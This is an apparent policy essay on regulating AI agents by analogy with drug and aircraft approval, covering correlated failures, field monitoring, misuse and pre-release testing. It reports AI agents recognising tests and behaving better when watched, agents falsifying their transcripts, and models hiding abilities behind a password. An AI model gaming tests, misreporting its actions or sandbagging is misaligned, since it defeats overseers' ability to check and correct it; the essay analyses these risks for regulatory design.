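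The closest medical equivalent to a fault shared by every copy of an agent is a contaminated batch of a drug. But patients take a batch over weeks or months, whereas every copy of an agent may encounter the fault's trigger in the same minute. A staged rollout limits the damage only if the trigger occurs during the early stages. For example, a rollout that began and ended in 2027 would not reveal that an agent mishandles 29 February, because 2027 is not a leap year.

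Separate systems can also fail together because of how they interact. *Certified Safe* cites the 2010 crash, when trading algorithms briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share prices, and warns that a regulator could check a model against every threat on a list and still miss a combination of them. The AI Now Institute's memo *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* suggests that financial regulation, with its treatment of systemic risk, may be a better guide than the FDA for the base models that many products share. Bank regulators run stress tests to see whether several banks would survive the same shock. An AI regulator could similarly examine what would happen if the model behind a country's payment, hospital and delivery agents went wrong, and whether those services could run without it.

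### When the product can recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an agent may be able to tell that it is being tested from clues such as invented names, an oddly empty website or the wording of its instructions. Researchers have repeatedly found that advanced models can often recognise tests, and in some experiments models behaved better when they seemed to believe they were being tested. However, in Anthropic's re-runs of a break-in, recognising a real target more often did not make the model behave better.

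Agents may also respond to monitoring itself, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face did when they learned to falsify their transcripts.

Test results can mislead even without any of this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The most likely explanation is that the new customers behaved differently.

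Field evidence is the best defence against both problems. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and an employee later told regulators about the devices. The equivalent for agents is to compare their failure rate in tests with the rate in outside records they don't control, such as disputed payments.

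But this works only for failures that happen fairly often. If an agent behaved well until it had an unusually good opportunity to do something dangerous, its field record would show no problems until then. Testers can make their tests more realistic, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises when it is being tested, but neither method is yet dependable enough to rule out the danger.

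### Harm to people who aren't the user

A drug's side effects usually harm the person who takes it, who therefore has a reason to complain. AI Now distinguishes the "users" of an AI system, who buy it, from its "subjects", the people it is used on, who often have less power. If an employer uses an agent to screen job applications, the employer may be pleased with it even though it harms the applicants.

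The harm to each applicant may be too small to notice. Suppose the agent lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. It then refuses 91 of every 100 older applicants instead of 90, and nobody can tell which one would otherwise have been interviewed. Among 100,000 older applicants, that is 1,000 lost interviews, but no individual case would stand out as one to report. Reading every file would not help much, because each refusal could look reasonable. An analyst would need about 13,500 applications from each of two comparable groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in interview rates.

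Medical researchers have searched patient records to find harms that individual reports don't reveal, such as rofecoxib's link to heart attacks. Medicine also monitors antibiotic resistance, a harm that falls largely on people other than the patient taking the drug. Laboratories test bacteria from many patients and track the share that survive each drug, because no individual report could show that resistance is spreading. Regulators could likewise draw random samples of agents' decisions, or send agents matched pairs of fictitious applications.

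The hardest cases are those in which everyone is exposed. If every law firm gives its routine research to agents and young lawyers learn less as a result, no unexposed firms are left for comparison. Regulators would have to start measuring before adoption is complete, or compare regions that adopted agents at different times.

### Misuse

Reporting systems for side effects are built on the assumption that the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer all want the drug to be safe. Someone who uses an agent to steal money will not report the theft. Opioids posed the same problem, and American authorities built separate systems to track abuse and diversion (the movement of legal drugs into illegal supply). These systems use data from overdoses, calls to poison centres, police investigations and interviews with people entering treatment. Manufacturers and distributors must also report their sales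 of the most tightly controlled drugs, and distributors must flag suspicious orders.

Sales records can reveal a problem even when nobody has reported harm. Wholesalers sent nearly nine million opioid pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The shipments continued because nobody with the power to stop them acted on the records. AI developers have comparable records of accounts, payments and patterns of use, except for downloaded models, and could have a similar duty to report suspicious customers.

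Misuse also changes in response to controls. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin introduced pills that were harder to crush and inject. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed people in treatment for opioid dependence and found that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36% to 13% within two years. But many had switched to other opioids, including heroin. Criminals who lose access to one agent can also move to another. A low rate of misuse this year is therefore weak evidence of next year's rate, particularly after a model gains a new ability.

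Field monitoring can still limit ordinary fraud, since banks and victims notice it and developers can close accounts. It is a poor safeguard against agents helping someone build a biological weapon, because a single success could be catastrophic.

### The dispute over approval

Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Hinton wants developers to present evidence of safety to independent assessors before release, and thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* proposed independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and a ban on the most dangerous ones.

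The history of drugs partly supports this view. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a liquid used as antifreeze, checked the mixture's taste, appearance and smell, and shipped it around the country. More than 100 people died. A simple laboratory test for toxicity would have found the poison before anyone took the drug. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

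Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined FDA-style approval for AI in a 2024 paper, "An FDA for AI?". They saw strengths in approval, since companies run more tests when a regulator's standard is higher than their own, and have reason to behave well because they will need its approval for future products. But they concluded that simply copying the FDA would suit advanced AI badly. The product is hard to define when many companies modify it, and the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond its users. They wrote that approval belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". They wanted regulators to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods first.

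*Certified Safe* takes many of these objections seriously and proposes a system anyway, modelled mainly on the approval of aircraft. It would work in stages:

- Before training a model above a threshold of computing power, a developer would need permission, based on its security measures and its estimates of what the model will be able to do.
- During training, the regulator would list what the model must satisfy, and the developer would plan an experiment for each requirement.
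- After training, the regulator would check the results, repeat some experiments and issue a document stating the permitted uses. Any other use would be illegal.
- After release, the developer would repeat tests and report incidents and near misses, and the regulator would carry out inspections.

Approval would thus supplement surveillance rather than replace it. The early stages also matter. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

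The proposal rates several of its own problems as "deep", including writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them, and detecting a company that secretly uses an unapproved model internally. Researchers have shown that a model can hide an ability until it receives a password, so a developer could present a weakened version for testing. A fixed computing threshold covers more small developers as training gets cheaper, but raising it could let dangerous models through.

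Aviation also offers a warning, because both the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX and the response to evidence from the field failed. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to waive one requirement for the plane and concealed what it knew about an unsafe system. After the first crash in 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying, and a second crash within five months brought the death toll to 346.

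Much of the dispute is over whether reliable tests have to exist before approval can begin. Gailmard and colleagues start with field reports because many risks depend on context and may show up only after release. They add that licensing needs staff and money, and that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of just $10 million in 2024. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), the law professor Amy Kapczynski takes the opposite view, arguing that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

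Kapczynski's argument seems stronger for the gravest risks. The 1938 drug law began with a crude check that gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress tightened it after thalidomide. An AI regulator could also begin with a few questions, such as whether a model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided, and add more as testing improves. It would not have to certify that an agent will never make smaller mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file.

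Some developers accept a narrow version. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nearly all ordinary harm would be left to other rules, and somebody would still have to judge whether a model poses such a threat. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new rules in general and asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, which is funded by the American brokers it regulates. AI Now sees a danger in that kind of funding, since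 even the FDA has to account for its budget to the drug companies whose fees support it.

### What to test and what to watch

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One of its questions, according to DHInsights, is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. For AI agents, whether to make that trade should depend on the harm they could cause.

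| Risk | Use of field evidence | Use of tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files and wrong payments | Measure the rate and catch bad updates | Remove obvious faults |
| Small harms spread over many people | Compare large groups | Try matched cases |
| Fraud and other common misuse | Trace accounts and new methods | Measure how easily users defeat the safeguards |
| Many copies failing together | Find shared faults in a staged rollout | Simulate shared shocks |
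| Mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks | Collect near misses and check safeguards | Decide whether to release the agent at all |

The first three risks can be managed using field evidence because society can withstand the early cases, and there will be enough of them to learn from. This approach also requires that the developer can still correct the agent. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so safety must depend much more on testing before release, even for misuse that would otherwise be manageable. Correlated failure is an intermediate case, and the argument for testing first gets stronger as more essential services depend on one model.

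For the last row, the most useful tests measure what an agent can do rather than how it usually behaves. If an agent can't carry out a major cyberattack even when experts give it good tools and train it for the task, whether it can recognise a test matters less, though testers must still check that it isn't hiding its ability. If it can carry out the attack, good behaviour in a few thousand tests is weak evidence that it is safe, and the developer should have to show that the safeguards would hold against an agent or a user trying to get past them.

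Developers should run these tests before giving a model internet access or wide internal use, since the harm can start there. The results also go out of date, because a model that fails at a dangerous task in January may succeed in June with better tools, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers should therefore repeat the tests as tools improve, and sooner if a near miss reveals an ability that the earlier tests did not find.
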